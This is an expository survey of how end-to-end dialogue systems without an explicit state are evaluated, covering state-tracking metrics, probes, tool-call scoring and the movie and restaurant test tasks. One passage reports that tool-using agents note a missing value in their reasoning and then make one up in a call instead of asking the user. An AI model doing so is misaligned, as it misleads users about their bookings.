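# Evaluating end-to-end dialogue systems that keep no explicit dialogue state

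## Dialogue systems with and without an explicit state

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in writing or speech. A task-oriented system helps the user get something done, such as booking a table or finding a train, while an open-conversation system, or chatbot, talks about whatever comes up. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, note that both kinds have objectives, but that typically only task-oriented systems have a well-defined measure of performance tied to completing the task. An evaluator can check whether a restaurant has the booking a user asked for, but has no comparable way to check whether a chat about films went well. Many real services have to do both kinds of dialogue. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Dialogue Systems*, cite a finding that nearly 80%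 of utterances in an online shopping setting were chit-chat.

Task-oriented systems traditionally kept a structured record of what the user wanted, which evaluators could compare with a correct one after every turn. Many newer systems keep no such record. They produce a reply, or a command to other software, from the conversation so far, so evaluators have to score something else.

### A restaurant booking and its state

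In an invented example, a user asks for an Italian restaurant in the city centre, and the system asks about price. The user wants somewhere cheap, and the system proposes a restaurant. The user then asks for a table for four on Friday at seven, but in the next turn moves the booking to eight and asks for the restaurant's phone number.

The dialogue state is the structured record of what the user has asked for so far. Each field in it is a slot. After each of the four user turns, the state of this booking looks like this:

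| User turn | Food | Area | Price | People | Day | Time | Information requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Italian, in the centre | Italian | centre | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Somewhere cheap | Italian | centre | cheap | – | – | – | – |
| 3. Four people, Friday at seven | Italian | centre | cheap | 4 | Friday | 19:00 | – |
| 4. Eight instead; phone number? | Italian | centre | cheap | 4 | Friday | 20:00 | phone |

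Values carry over from turn to turn until the user changes them. A new value replaces the old one, so after the fourth turn the table no longer contains seven o'clock. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes informable slots, which the user can set to narrow the search, from requestable slots, whose values the user can ask for. Its system covered 99 restaurants in Cambridge, with three informable slots (food, price range and area) and six requestable ones. Many systems store probabilities instead of single values, so a system that is unsure whether it heard "seven" or "eleven" can keep both possibilities. Researchers call this version a belief state, and often use the term for any dialogue state.

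Designers choose how much information the state includes. In MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of some 10,000 written conversations between a tourist and an information clerk, the state covers the user's constraints and requests. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* that a user may simply want to confirm the time of a booking, and that slot values cannot represent this intention. A correct state can therefore lack information that the next reply depends on.

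### The chain of components

In the classic design, which Chen and colleagues describe, four components run in sequence. On the second turn of the booking, language understanding converts the user's words into "price = cheap". The state tracker adds this to the Italian food and central location from the previous turn. The policy then selects an action based on the state and the matching database results, in this case offering one of the restaurants found. Reply generation turns this action into a sentence. A spoken system adds a speech recogniser at the start and a synthesiser at the end.

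*Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Dodge, Gane and colleagues, 2015) divides dialogue systems more coarsely, into a state tracker and a response generator. Scoring a tracker is well defined given labelled conversations, but scoring a response generator usually takes human judgement because language allows so much variation. An end-to-end system has no tracker, so tests built for trackers cannot score it, and evaluators have to assess its responses, which is harder.

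*End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (Qin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons developers moved away from the chain of components. Separately trained components cannot share what they learn, and errors carry forward from one to the next. If the language understanding component wrongly outputs "Indian", every later component uses the wrong cuisine.

### The same booking end to end

The neural models of 2015 did without the whole chain. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network to read a conversation word by word and then predict the reply word by word. One experiment used chats from an IT helpdesk, and another used film subtitles. A network of this kind, trained on restaurant enquiries, might well answer the first turn of the booking by asking about price, because clerks in its training data often did. It would have no table of slots and would store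 "Italian" only as a pattern of numbers inside the network.

The helpdesk samples show how unreliable that can be. In one, the user says at the outset that the computer runs Linux. The model later asks whether it is a Windows machine, remarks that it has Linux, and then asks which version of Windows it is. The network also could not look anything up. Wen and colleagues raised this as a general objection to the early models, which could chat but not consult a database. The network might have named a restaurant, but only one that appeared in its training text.

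Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, closed part of that gap. They used a version, without state labels, of restaurant conversations that other researchers had collected for a state-tracking competition, and treated each database query as another turn for the network to predict. When a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the east of town, the network writes a query containing "east" and "cheap", copying those words from the conversation without a tracker.

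A current language model with tools works on the same principle but has far more general abilities. *DarwinTOD* (2026) describes two such systems, AutoTOD and AgentTOD, in which a large language model decides when to call outside software. For the booking, a developer might give the model written instructions and two tools, one that searches for restaurants and one that reserves tables. After the second turn, the model calls the search tool with the values Italian, centre and cheap. The software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model writes its proposal. After the third turn, the model calls the reservation tool for four people on Friday at 19:00, and after the fourth, it makes another call to change the time.

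The contents of a tool call look much like a row of the table above, and an evaluator can read them. But they include only what the tool accepts, and a turn without a call leaves no such record. If the final call has the wrong hour, an evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the model failed to register the change or registered it but still used the old value.

Something like a state may nevertheless exist inside the model. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for such a state in eight language models using probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Just before the model acted, the probes could identify fairly well which slots the user had constrained, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.75 to 0.81. But at that point they recovered the exact values only 18% to 31% of the time, compared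 with 96% to 99% at the place in the conversation where the user had stated them.

When a user changed a value, the old one stayed readable at its original mention and still had some influence. Hiding that mention from the model weakened its preference for the old value, though on average less than half as much as when the value was current. So in the booking, "seven" and "eight" are both still there at the end, and the model has to pick the right one each time it acts, whereas a tracker would have overwritten "seven".

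Probes do not replace a state tracker. Training them requires both access to the model's internals and conversations already labelled with the correct state. Probes can also miss information the model has. When the probe chose the wrong one of two competing values, three of the larger models still chose the correct one 76% to 82% of the time.

### Systems in between

Many systems fall between a chain of separate modules and a pure end-to-end model. Developers train them as one network, or nearly so, but the systems still write out a state. Wen and colleagues call their restaurant system "end-to-end trainable", and explain in a footnote that every module except the database operator can learn from data. Belief trackers are a central part of the system. When the researchers removed the trackers for requestable slots, task success on recorded conversations fell from about 75% to 31%, although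 the system still usually found the right restaurant.

In *Sequicity*, Lei, Jin and colleagues (2018) went further and had a single model write the state as text, called a belief span. At turn $t$, the model reads the previous belief span $B_{t-1}$, its own previous reply $R_{t-1}$ and the user's new words $U_t$, and writes an updated span $B_t$. After a database search on $B_t$, the model writes the reply $R_t$ using the span and the search result. After the second turn of the booking, the span's constraints field would contain "Italian ; centre ; cheap" and its requests field would be empty. An evaluator can inspect the span, which is hidden from the user.

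The span stores values without their slot names. This is harmless when the only subject is restaurants. On MultiWOZ, where one conversation may cover a hotel, a train and a taxi, Takanobu and colleagues found that Sequicity offered something matching the user's constraints only 14% of the time. They attributed this to the model copying values without distinguishing which domain or slot they belonged to.

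Does "end-to-end" in a paper's title tell an evaluator whether there is a state to inspect? It does not, because authors use the term in at least three ways:

- The strictest definition comes from the corpus survey by Serban and colleagues: no sub-components to train, and one objective for all the parameters.
- Qin and colleagues call a system "modularly" end-to-end if it trains its components together and still produces a belief state. They reserve "fully" end-to-end for systems that need no intermediate labels and whose database lookup is itself part of the trainable network.
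- A 2025 thesis, *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, applies "modular end-to-end" to the traditional chain and "fully end-to-end" to any single network that takes over the work of all four components.

As a result, individual systems get conflicting labels. Takanobu and colleagues class Sequicity as end-to-end, while Qin and colleagues class it as modular. The title of the 2021 UBAR paper includes "towards fully end-to-end", yet the model uses the belief states of every turn so far. *MOSS* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2019) presents an "End-to-End Dialog System Framework" that learns from labels for all four components, including state tracking. A language model with tools needs no state, but it doesn't meet Qin and colleagues' criterion for "fully" end-to-end because its database is outside the network.

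The distinction is also blurred by newer agents that keep an explicit state. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a structured state and discards the conversation history. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) argues that fixed slots suit tool-using agents badly, and instead gives the agent an explicit record that separates facts obtained from tools from judgements about the user's task. An evaluator does better to check whether the running system records its interpretation of what the user wants at each turn than to rely on the system's label.

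### What an evaluator can observe

| | Chain of components | One network with a belief span | Neural model of 2015 | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | after every turn | after every turn | hidden | hidden; probes recover part |
| Replies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Database queries or tool calls | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Database afterwards | if the system can make bookings | if the system can make bookings | no database | if the tools can make changes |
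| User's opinion | live conversations only | live conversations only | live conversations only | live conversations only |

Evaluating only the replies, the database or user ratings is not enough. A reply can announce a booking that the system never made. Checking the database catches this error, but doesn't show whether the system asked for the time once or five times. Users notice repeated questions, but may be satisfied because they don't know that their booking doesn't exist.

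The last row depends on how the evaluator runs the test. In corpus-based evaluation, the system answers at fixed points in recorded conversations. In live evaluation, it holds new conversations with a person or with a program that plays the user. Wen and colleagues tested the same restaurant system both ways. On recorded conversations it succeeded 84% of the time, which meant offering a restaurant that fitted the task and answering every request. In 245 live conversations, paid participants reported success 98% of the time. The two figures are hard to compare because the first was checked against the assigned task and the second was the participants' own judgement.

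A more basic limitation of recorded conversations is that the user's replies are fixed, whatever the system under test says. If the clerk in the recording asked about price but the system asks which day the user has in mind, the next user turn is still "somewhere cheap". In a live test, the user responds to the system's own question, and the system has to continue from that response. Takanobu and colleagues found that scores for single components on single turns did not always agree with how well whole systems did in complete conversations.

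After a user asks to book an Italian restaurant in the centre, the system could reasonably ask about price, ask about the day, say how many such restaurants there are, or recommend one. The dialogue state has only one correct value at that point, Italian and centre, but many replies are appropriate. Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019), in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, observe that task-oriented dialogue allows multiple appropriate replies just as chat does, but the collected data contain one reference reply for each context.

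Eric and Manning found this problem in their own results. When a user asked for an Australian restaurant, the reference reply checked that the system had understood the request. Their model instead asked what part of town the user preferred, and the scoring marked this down. Under their strictest measure, which required every word to match, their best model got 48% of replies right and only 1.5% of whole conversations. The failures included both real errors and sensible replies that the clerk happened not to give, and the scores do not separate the two.

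Zhang and colleagues could recover some of the missing alternatives because MultiWOZ has state labels. They searched the training data for other turns with the same state and collected the different actions that clerks had taken in those turns. Without such labels, a recorded conversation shows one human reply per turn but not which other replies would have been acceptable.

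## What state-tracking tests measure and why they do not transfer

Evaluators can also use state labels to test a tracker directly. They run the tracker over a recorded conversation and compare its slots and values with the labelled ones after every turn. Until 2013, research groups used different recordings and measures, so their results were hard to compare. The Dialog State Tracking Challenges then gave them the first shared test data and metrics (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016, *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*).

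### The Dialog State Tracking Challenges

The first challenge, in 2013, used conversations about bus timetables and assumed that each user wanted one journey throughout. The second moved to restaurants and let users change their minds. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes how paid callers phoned automated restaurant guides with instructions about area, price and food. If nothing matched, the caller had to look for an alternative, such as Indian food instead of Italian. Callers changed a constraint in about 40% of the calls.

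Crowd workers transcribed the audio, a program turned each transcript into a formal description of what the user meant, and the organisers corrected the program's output by hand. Simple rules then computed the correct state at each turn. The state consisted of the user's constraints, the information requested, and the "search method", which recorded whether the user was setting constraints, asking for alternatives, naming a restaurant or ending the call.

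In a sample dialogue from the paper, the system asks which part of town the caller wants, and the caller answers "The north uh area". The language understanding component gives North African food a probability of 0.2 and the north of town only 0.1. The tracker keeps that order, so its top guess is wrong. The system repeats the question, and the caller asks for a cheap place in the north. The tracker then has the right constraints for the remaining three of the four turns, even after the caller switches to the south. At the last turn it gets the search method wrong, which is scored separately.

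Trackers reported probabilities, so there were many ways to score them, and the organisers computed 815 measures for each tracker. They advised teams to concentrate on nine. For each part of the state, these covered the accuracy of the top guess, the quality of the probabilities and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The best of the 31 entries got all the constraints right in 78.4% of the turns scored, compared with 71.9% for a simple baseline that allowed for users changing their minds. The organisers also calculated that a tracker that always chose the correct value if the language understanding component had suggested it would score only 85.0%. Many of the errors therefore arose before tracking began, and a tracker could avoid them only by using another source, such as the speech recogniser's output.

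By 2019 the series had become the Dialog System Technology Challenge, and state tracking was one of several tracks. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) reports a best score of 86.5% on a new dataset covering many services, compared with 25.4% for the baseline. The runner-up did better than the winning team at identifying the user's current intent and the information requested.

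### Slot accuracy and joint goal accuracy

Two measures dominate this work, and *ASSIST* (2022) defines both plainly. Slot accuracy is the share of turns at which a slot has the correct value, averaged over all slots. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot is correct. For $T$ turns and $N$ slots, let $c_{t,s}$ be 1 if the tracker has slot $s$ right at turn $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then

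$$\text{slot accuracy} = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{N} c_{t,s} \qquad\qquad \text{joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{s=1}^{N} c_{t,s}$$

The product is 1 only if every slot is right, so a single wrong slot costs the whole turn.

In an invented booking with three slots, the tracker mishears "seven" as "eleven" at the second turn:

| User turn | Correct food, area, time | Tracker's food, area, time | Slots right | Whole state right |
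|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Italian food | Italian, –, – | Italian, –, – | 3 | yes |
| 2. At seven | Italian, –, 19:00 | Italian, –, 23:00 | 2 | no |
| 3. In the centre | Italian, centre, 19:00 | Italian, centre, 23:00 | 2 | no |
| 4. Is there parking? | Italian, centre, 19:00 | Italian, centre, 23:00 | 2 | no |
| 5. No, seven, not eleven | Italian, centre, 19:00 | Italian, centre, 19:00 | 3 | yes |

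Before the fifth turn, the system reads the details back, and the user corrects the time. The system then books the right table at the right time, even though its slot accuracy is 12/15 (80%) and its joint goal accuracy is 2/5 (40%).

Suppose a different tracker gets the first four turns right. On the fifth, the user moves the booking to eight o'clock and the tracker misses the change. Its slot accuracy is 14/15 and its joint goal accuracy is 4/5, both much better than before, but the user still ends up with a table at the wrong time. Both measures weight every turn equally, whether or not the system acts on the state at that turn.

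Joint goal accuracy also penalizes early mistakes heavily. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) points out that a tracker that misreads one value and carries it forward scores zero at every later turn, even if it handles everything the user says next correctly. In the paper's analysis of MultiWOZ 2.1, the final state was wrong in 642 of 999 test dialogues, and the first error in those dialogues usually came near the beginning.

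Slot accuracy has the opposite fault, because most slots are empty most of the time. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives an example with 135 possible slots, in which the tracker correctly leaves 130 empty but gets two of the five that matter wrong. Its slot accuracy is still 133/135, or about 98%. The paper does not report slot accuracy on MultiWOZ for this reason.

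Researchers have proposed several fixes. *ASSIST* adds "joint turn accuracy", which checks only the slots the user mentions in the current turn. In the booking above, it would count one mistake, at the second turn, instead of three. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of state tracking, describes two more: relative slot accuracy, which ignores slots nobody has mentioned, and flexible goal accuracy, which penalizes errors left over from earlier turns less heavily. None of these has replaced the original metrics, and *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still uses joint goal accuracy and slot accuracy as its main metrics.

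The repairs change how the errors add up, but all of these measures need a predicted state to compare with the label.

### Why an end-to-end system cannot take the test

State-tracking tests do not transfer to end-to-end systems mainly because these systems have no explicit tracker to test, as Dodge and colleagues argued in 2015. Suppose a user asks for an Italian restaurant in the centre and the system replies, "What price range?" The label for that turn is "food = Italian, area = centre", but the reply contains neither value. A system that understood the request perfectly could give this reply, and so could one that asks every user about price.

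*Explicit State Tracking with Semi-Supervision for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) compared its own system, which had a tracker, with KVRN, which did not. Joint goal accuracy did not apply to KVRN, so the paper used "entity match rate" instead, which checks whether the constraints are right at the last point where the system refers to something in the database. This gives one result per dialogue, so unlike joint goal accuracy, it does not show at which turn a system went wrong.

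Dodge and colleagues also objected that tracking tests need detailed annotation of the state and a precise definition of what each user wants, which they thought would not scale to large domains or varied language. They made the same objection to PARADISE, a 1997 framework for scoring whole conversations, which they grouped with tracking tests. The objection would apply even if every end-to-end system could output a state.

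The labels in the second challenge depended heavily on a small, closed domain. Users could constrain four slots, with 5 areas, 91 types of food, 113 restaurant names and 3 price ranges. Each slot could also be "no preference" or "not yet mentioned", which gives 7 × 93 × 115 × 5 = 374,325 possible sets of constraints. A designer can still list all the permitted values on a page or two. A tool-using agent that handles refunds, travel changes and account problems has no such list. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* makes this point about agents in general, whose users bring up open-ended entities, change their constraints and have several goals that depend on one another.

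Labels made for one schema are also of little use for another. The second challenge's state includes the search method, but the MultiWOZ state does not. *Do you follow me?* compares eight datasets, of which six represent the state as slots and values, one as a program and one as an action. An evaluator who changes the schema has to relabel the conversations or find a reliable way to convert the labels.

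The recordings cause a further problem, which affects trackers as well as end-to-end systems. Henderson and colleagues chose recordings so that every team could work on the same dialogues without building a complete system and recruiting users. They knew that installing a tracker changes how the system behaves, so the conversations no longer resemble the recorded ones. To imitate this, they took all 1,117 test calls from a version of the system that did not appear in the training data. Every team's improvement over the baseline was smaller on these calls than on the development set, in some cases drastically smaller.

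But even in those calls, users were not responding to the tracker under test. In the worked example, the user says "seven, not eleven" because the system has just read out the wrong time. If the recording had come from a system that heard "seven" correctly, the user would have had nothing to correct. A tracker that misheard the time would then stay wrong at the fifth turn, and its joint goal accuracy would fall from 2/5 to 1/5. The evaluator would not learn whether a confirmation question could have saved the booking. Other researchers later converted the restaurant dialogues into reply-selection tasks, which need no state from the system.

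### Tracker scores and completed tasks

The challenges scored trackers on the assumption that better tracking makes a better dialogue system. Henderson and colleagues left this assumption for future work to verify, though they had some encouraging evidence. In a 2004 study by Higashinaka and colleagues, two measures of how well a tracker updates its state correlated highly with dialogue success.

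In 2014, Sungjin Lee trained a dialogue policy on the output of each challenge entry and found that better tracking went with better dialogue performance. So a developer who can retrain the rest of the system around a new tracker has some reason to care about the tracker's score.

In 2020, Takanobu and colleagues assembled complete systems from interchangeable parts and tested each one on the same 1,000 MultiWOZ tasks with a simulated user. A conversation succeeded only if, within 20 turns, the system offered something that met all the user's constraints and supplied all the information requested. Four of the systems had the same hand-written policy and the same method of producing replies, and differed only in their tracker, which inferred the state directly from the user's words. A fifth system used the same policy and reply method, but a BERT language model first identified the user's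 intentions and slot values, and simple rules then updated the state.

| Tracker | Slot accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDBT | 89.53% | 15.57% | 18.8% |
| SUMBT | 96.44% | 46.65% | 27.8% |
| TRADE | 96.92% | 48.62% | 22.4% |
| COMER | 95.52% | 48.79% | 17.3% |
| Rules behind BERT | not reported | not reported | 80.9% |

TRADE beat SUMBT on both tracking measures but completed fewer tasks. The 5.4-point difference in task success is nearly three standard errors with 1,000 conversations each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. COMER had the best joint goal accuracy of the four trackers but completed the fewest tasks in this system, fewer even than MDBT, whose joint goal accuracy was less than a third as high.

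The researchers suggest that errors in the MultiWOZ labels may have caused the reversals among the four trackers. They attribute the much larger gap between all four and the rule-based system to missing information. The four trackers passed on only slot values, whereas BERT also passed on what the user was trying to do, which the hand-written policy could not recover from the values alone. When the researchers replaced that policy with one that also used the user's words, success rose from 27.8% to 40.4% with SUMBT and from 22.4% to 30.8% with TRADE. SUMBT kept its lead, so the reversal did not depend on the hand-written policy.

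The 80.9% calls for some caution because the simulated user and the winning system had the same design, which may have made them unusually compatible. Both combined a trained understanding module, a hand-written policy and replies retrieved from the corpus. With human users, the winning system's success rate fell to 62%, still far ahead of the SUMBT system's 27%. Takanobu and colleagues did not test the TRADE system with people, so the evidence for the reversal between those two trackers comes only from simulated users.

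The study also provides little evidence about systems that keep no state, because both models it listed as "end-to-end" wrote out a belief span. Sequicity completed 11.8% of tasks, and DAMD, which also wrote out the user's and the system's actions, completed 48.5%. These results cannot show whether leaving out the state helps or harms a system.

Tests with fixed contexts can hide how a system handles its own earlier mistakes. Sequicity and DAMD had success rates of 45.3% and 60.4% in corpus-based tests, where the earlier conversation was always correct. When they were tested over whole conversations, they had to continue from their own mistakes.

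Lee's finding and the 2020 results are compatible. A policy trained on a tracker's output can adapt to that tracker's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a fixed policy may need exactly the information that a tracker leaves out. These systems are all old, but a recent experiment suggests that language models can also fail a task even when the state is correct. Dokme and Heck ran five open-weight models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on simulated MultiWOZ tasks. Unaided, the models wrote a fully correct database query 31.8% of the time and completed 27.2% of tasks. When the researchers built the queries from the true state instead, 98.3% of them were correct, but task success rose only to 42.3%. The models still chose the domain and handled everything after the search.

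### Asking a language model for its state

An evaluator can show a modern language model the conversation, list the slots and ask it to fill them in, which was not possible with the networks of 2015. The answer looks like a tracker's output, and joint goal accuracy applies to it unchanged. This seems to answer the main point of Dodge and colleagues' argument.

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested instruction-tuned models of the time. They scored the state, the wording of the replies and the success of the dialogue, and accepted slot values with small typing differences. The models tracked the state worse than specialised trackers did, but showed some ability to complete dialogues successfully when given the correct slot values. On one of the two datasets, a dialogue counted as successful only if the system had captured every slot correctly,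 so the tracking score there was not independent evidence of success.

Prompted tracking improved quickly. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) had models express the state as a function call, the format they already used for software tools. With ChatGPT, this beat the previous best average joint goal accuracy by 5.6%. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) tested whether tracking gets worse when a second user joins the conversation. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models ordinary prompts containing a task description, slot definitions and the dialogue so far. The evaluator still has to supply a schema and labelled conversations to mark the answers against, so prompting does not reduce the cost of labels.

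It also leaves open whether the state a model writes for the evaluator is the one that guides its actions. An experiment by Dokme and Heck bears on this question. In one condition, a language model wrote out a complete state, a program turned that state into a database query, and the researchers compared this query with the one the same model had drafted directly from the conversation. When the direct query was correct, the query built from the written state was also correct only 50.3% of the time. When the direct query was wrong, the written state led to a correct one 20.9% of the time. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised these figures only slightly, to 52.3% and 25.1%.

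An evaluator who scored only the written states would therefore have recorded failures where the model acted correctly and successes where it did not. Larger models may well be more consistent than these five, but a high tracking score does not establish consistency, which has to be measured for each model. The score does show that the model can extract the right values from the conversation when asked for them and given the slot names. This is useful for diagnosis, because a model that books the wrong hour and cannot state the right one has a different problem from a model that states the right hour and books another.

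If an evaluator asks the model to write its state before acting, the state becomes part of the text the model acts on, so the evaluator is testing a modified system. In Dokme and Heck's experiment, writing out the state and building queries from it raised task success from 27.2% to 32.8%. The evaluator can instead ask for the state in a separate copy of the conversation and keep the answer out of the original. This tests what the model can report without changing what it does.

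Using a separate tracker avoids that interference but measures the tracker instead of the end-to-end system. Dokme and Heck also trained a small model, T5, to track the state, and its queries were right more often than the prompted ones, at 54.9% against 35.3%. Running T5 alongside an end-to-end system would show what could be understood from the conversation, but not whether the system had understood it.

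### Probing for a hidden state

Dokme and Heck's probes measure the system more directly, since they do not ask it to do anything new. As with prompting, the score depends on how the evaluator measures. The probes seldom recovered exact values just before the model acted, but they did so 62% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, once the researchers had inserted the name of the slot. A low score at one position can simply mean that the evaluator looked too early.

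Probes were particularly weak at distinguishing current values from outdated ones, which is where an evaluator would most want to see a state. On dialogues adapted from MultiWOZ, their accuracy in choosing between the two values was 51% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A successful reading does not guarantee the right action either. In live simulated conversations, one of the models, Qwen-7B, left 687 required constraints out of its database queries. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions by whether a probe found the missing slot active and whether the model favoured the correct value when given the slot's name.

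| What the signals showed | Omissions |
|---|---|
| Slot not active | 230 |
| Slot active, but the model favoured a wrong value | 38 |
| Slot active and no wrong value favoured, but constraint missing from the query | 197 |
| Unclear | 222 |

In the 197 cases on the third row, the model seems to have had the information it needed. A probe-based test would have counted these cases as correct, but the query was still wrong. The researchers then added only the missing slot's name to the query and let the model supply the value, which repaired 93% of these omissions, compared with 48% of the omissions where the slot was not active. For Llama-8B, the figures were 49% and 13%. The categories are approximate, as the large "unclear" group suggests, but they help predict which errors adding the slot name will fix.

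Dokme and Heck then used the probes to correct queries before they reached the database. A small controller added or removed constraints according to the probe and took the values from the user's words. The share of fully correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and task success rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. So the probes pick up information that the model does not use. But evaluators of commercial systems will often lack the access that probes require.

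### Scoring the tool calls instead

The tool calls a system makes while doing its task are better evidence of its behaviour than a state it writes on request. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) ran language models on MultiWOZ with four search tools, four booking tools and no tracked state. A function call that the evaluator requests only for scoring is no better as evidence than a prompted state table, because it is not sent to a database and so has no consequences.

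Researchers have applied the old measures to these calls with few changes. *JTPRO* (2026) calls a tool's parameters "slots" and reports slot-filling accuracy for calls in which the agent chose the right tool, along with an overall success rate that requires the right tool, slots and values. *UniToolCall* (2026) uses a strict score, which is zero if any call in the conversation is flawed, and a flexible score, which is the proportion of correct calls. A conversation with four correct calls out of five gets a strict score of 0 and a flexible score of 0.8.

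This choice is similar to the one between joint goal accuracy and slot accuracy, and it has some of the same problems. Under the strict rule, an agent scores zero if it searches for the wrong cuisine, even if it notices the mistake, searches again and books correctly. The evaluator also needs a list of correct calls for each conversation, although different sequences of calls may lead to the same booking.

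An evaluator can also build a state from the agent's tool calls. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model keeps a running estimate of what the database would contain after each call. This is a form of state tracking, but the evaluator keeps the state, which describes the effects of the agent's actions. The agent doesn't have to produce a state, and it gets no credit for having the right information if it makes the wrong call.

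Some failures produce calls that look normal. *StateAlign* (2026) reports that agents often go ahead when they should ask the user for missing information, and that a model can note in its reasoning that a value is missing and then make one up in the call. Some agents trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original model on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark, but had higher rates of tool hallucination. If a user asks for a table without giving a time, an agent might book one for seven. It should have asked for the time, so the list of correct calls has no entry at that turn. Slot-filling accuracy of the kind *JTPRO* uses, which is computed only where the agent has chosen the correct tool, would exclude the turn.

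## Tests with an answer known in advance

Most points in a conversation allow many acceptable replies, but some questions have only one right answer. If a user asks who directed *Jumanji*, an evaluator can mark the reply without knowing the system's internal state. Dodge and colleagues had argued that state-tracking tests could not score end-to-end systems, and they built their replacement around such questions. They traced the idea of marking dialogue against a reference answer to a 1990 report by Lynette Hirschman and colleagues.

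### The movie tasks

Dodge and colleagues wrote four tasks about films. The first is question answering, with no earlier conversation to remember. They produced 10,000 test questions by taking facts from the Open Movie Database and swapping different names into question wordings that people had written.

The second task, recommendation, uses MovieLens, a site where people rate films out of five. The researchers wrote sentences that named up to eight films one person had rated five and asked for another suggestion. The correct answer was another film that the same person had rated five.

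The third task combines the first two in three exchanges. In one sample, the user lists some favourites and asks for a fantasy film (the correct answer is *Jumanji*), asks "Who directed that?" (Joe Johnston), and then asks for something more like Tim Burton's films (*Big Fish*). The system has to use the first answer to know what "that" refers to. In the fourth task, the system has to pick the real next comment in a Reddit discussion from 10,001 candidates.

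In all four tasks the system ranks possible answers instead of writing a sentence. The score is hits@k, the share of test items for which the correct answer is among the top $k$. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct answer to item $i$, then over $N$ items

$$\text{hits@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$ is 1 if the correct answer is in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise.

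| System | Questions (hits@1) | Recommendation (hits@100) | Both combined (hits@10) | Reddit (hits@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist method for the task | 90.7% | 19.2% | – | 23.7% |
| LSTM, a word-by-word network | 6.5% | 27.1% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Word embeddings | 50.9% | 29.2% | 65.9% | 27.6% |
| Memory network, one per task | 79.3% | 28.6% | 81.7% | 29.2% |
| Memory network, one for all tasks | 83.5% | 26.5% | 78.9% | 26.6% |

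A memory network stores sentences from the conversation and from a database, and learns which of them to use. It did well on every task, although a system built for question answering did better on the first. When Dodge and colleagues looked at each exchange separately, the memory network and the simpler embedding model did about equally well on the first reply, but the memory network did better on the second and third. The test can therefore show that a system is using the earlier conversation, even though nobody can see how it does so.

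The columns are not comparable. A system guessing at random would put the real Reddit comment in its top ten only 0.1% of the time, so 29.2% is far above chance. The same kind of network scored 63.7% on an Ubuntu helpdesk corpus, where it chose among ten candidates and a random guess would be right 10% of the time. A hits@k figure means little without both $k$ and the number of candidates. The recommendation scores also understate performance, because a person may like hundreds of films but only one counts as correct. Dodge and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound.

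### The restaurant tasks

In the movie tasks the system only ever answers questions. Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2017), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, wanted a test in which it also had to ask them. Their simulator draws up a request, such as an expensive British restaurant in London for six people, and turns it into a conversation using 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the system. To search for restaurants, the system issues an API call (an older name for a tool call) with four values: cuisine, location, party size and price range. There are five simulated tasks:

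1. Issuing API calls: the system asks for whatever is missing and then makes the call.
2. Updating API calls: the user changes the request up to four times, and the system makes a new call.
3. Displaying options: the system offers the restaurants found, from the highest rating to the lowest, until the user accepts one.
4. Providing extra information: the system gives the phone number, the address or both.
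5. Full dialogues: the system does all of this in one conversation.

The API call makes part of the hidden state visible. A system can ask the right questions without storing the answers, but it must eventually produce a call with all four values. If the call contains Paris instead of London, the evaluator can mark it wrong without any state labels.

Bordes and colleagues added a sixth task, built from real users' calls in the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge. They used the state labels only to construct API calls and search results, which they inserted into the conversations, and did not ask systems to predict the labels. They also gave the restaurants ratings so that the system's choice of restaurant would be predictable.

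### From single replies to whole conversations

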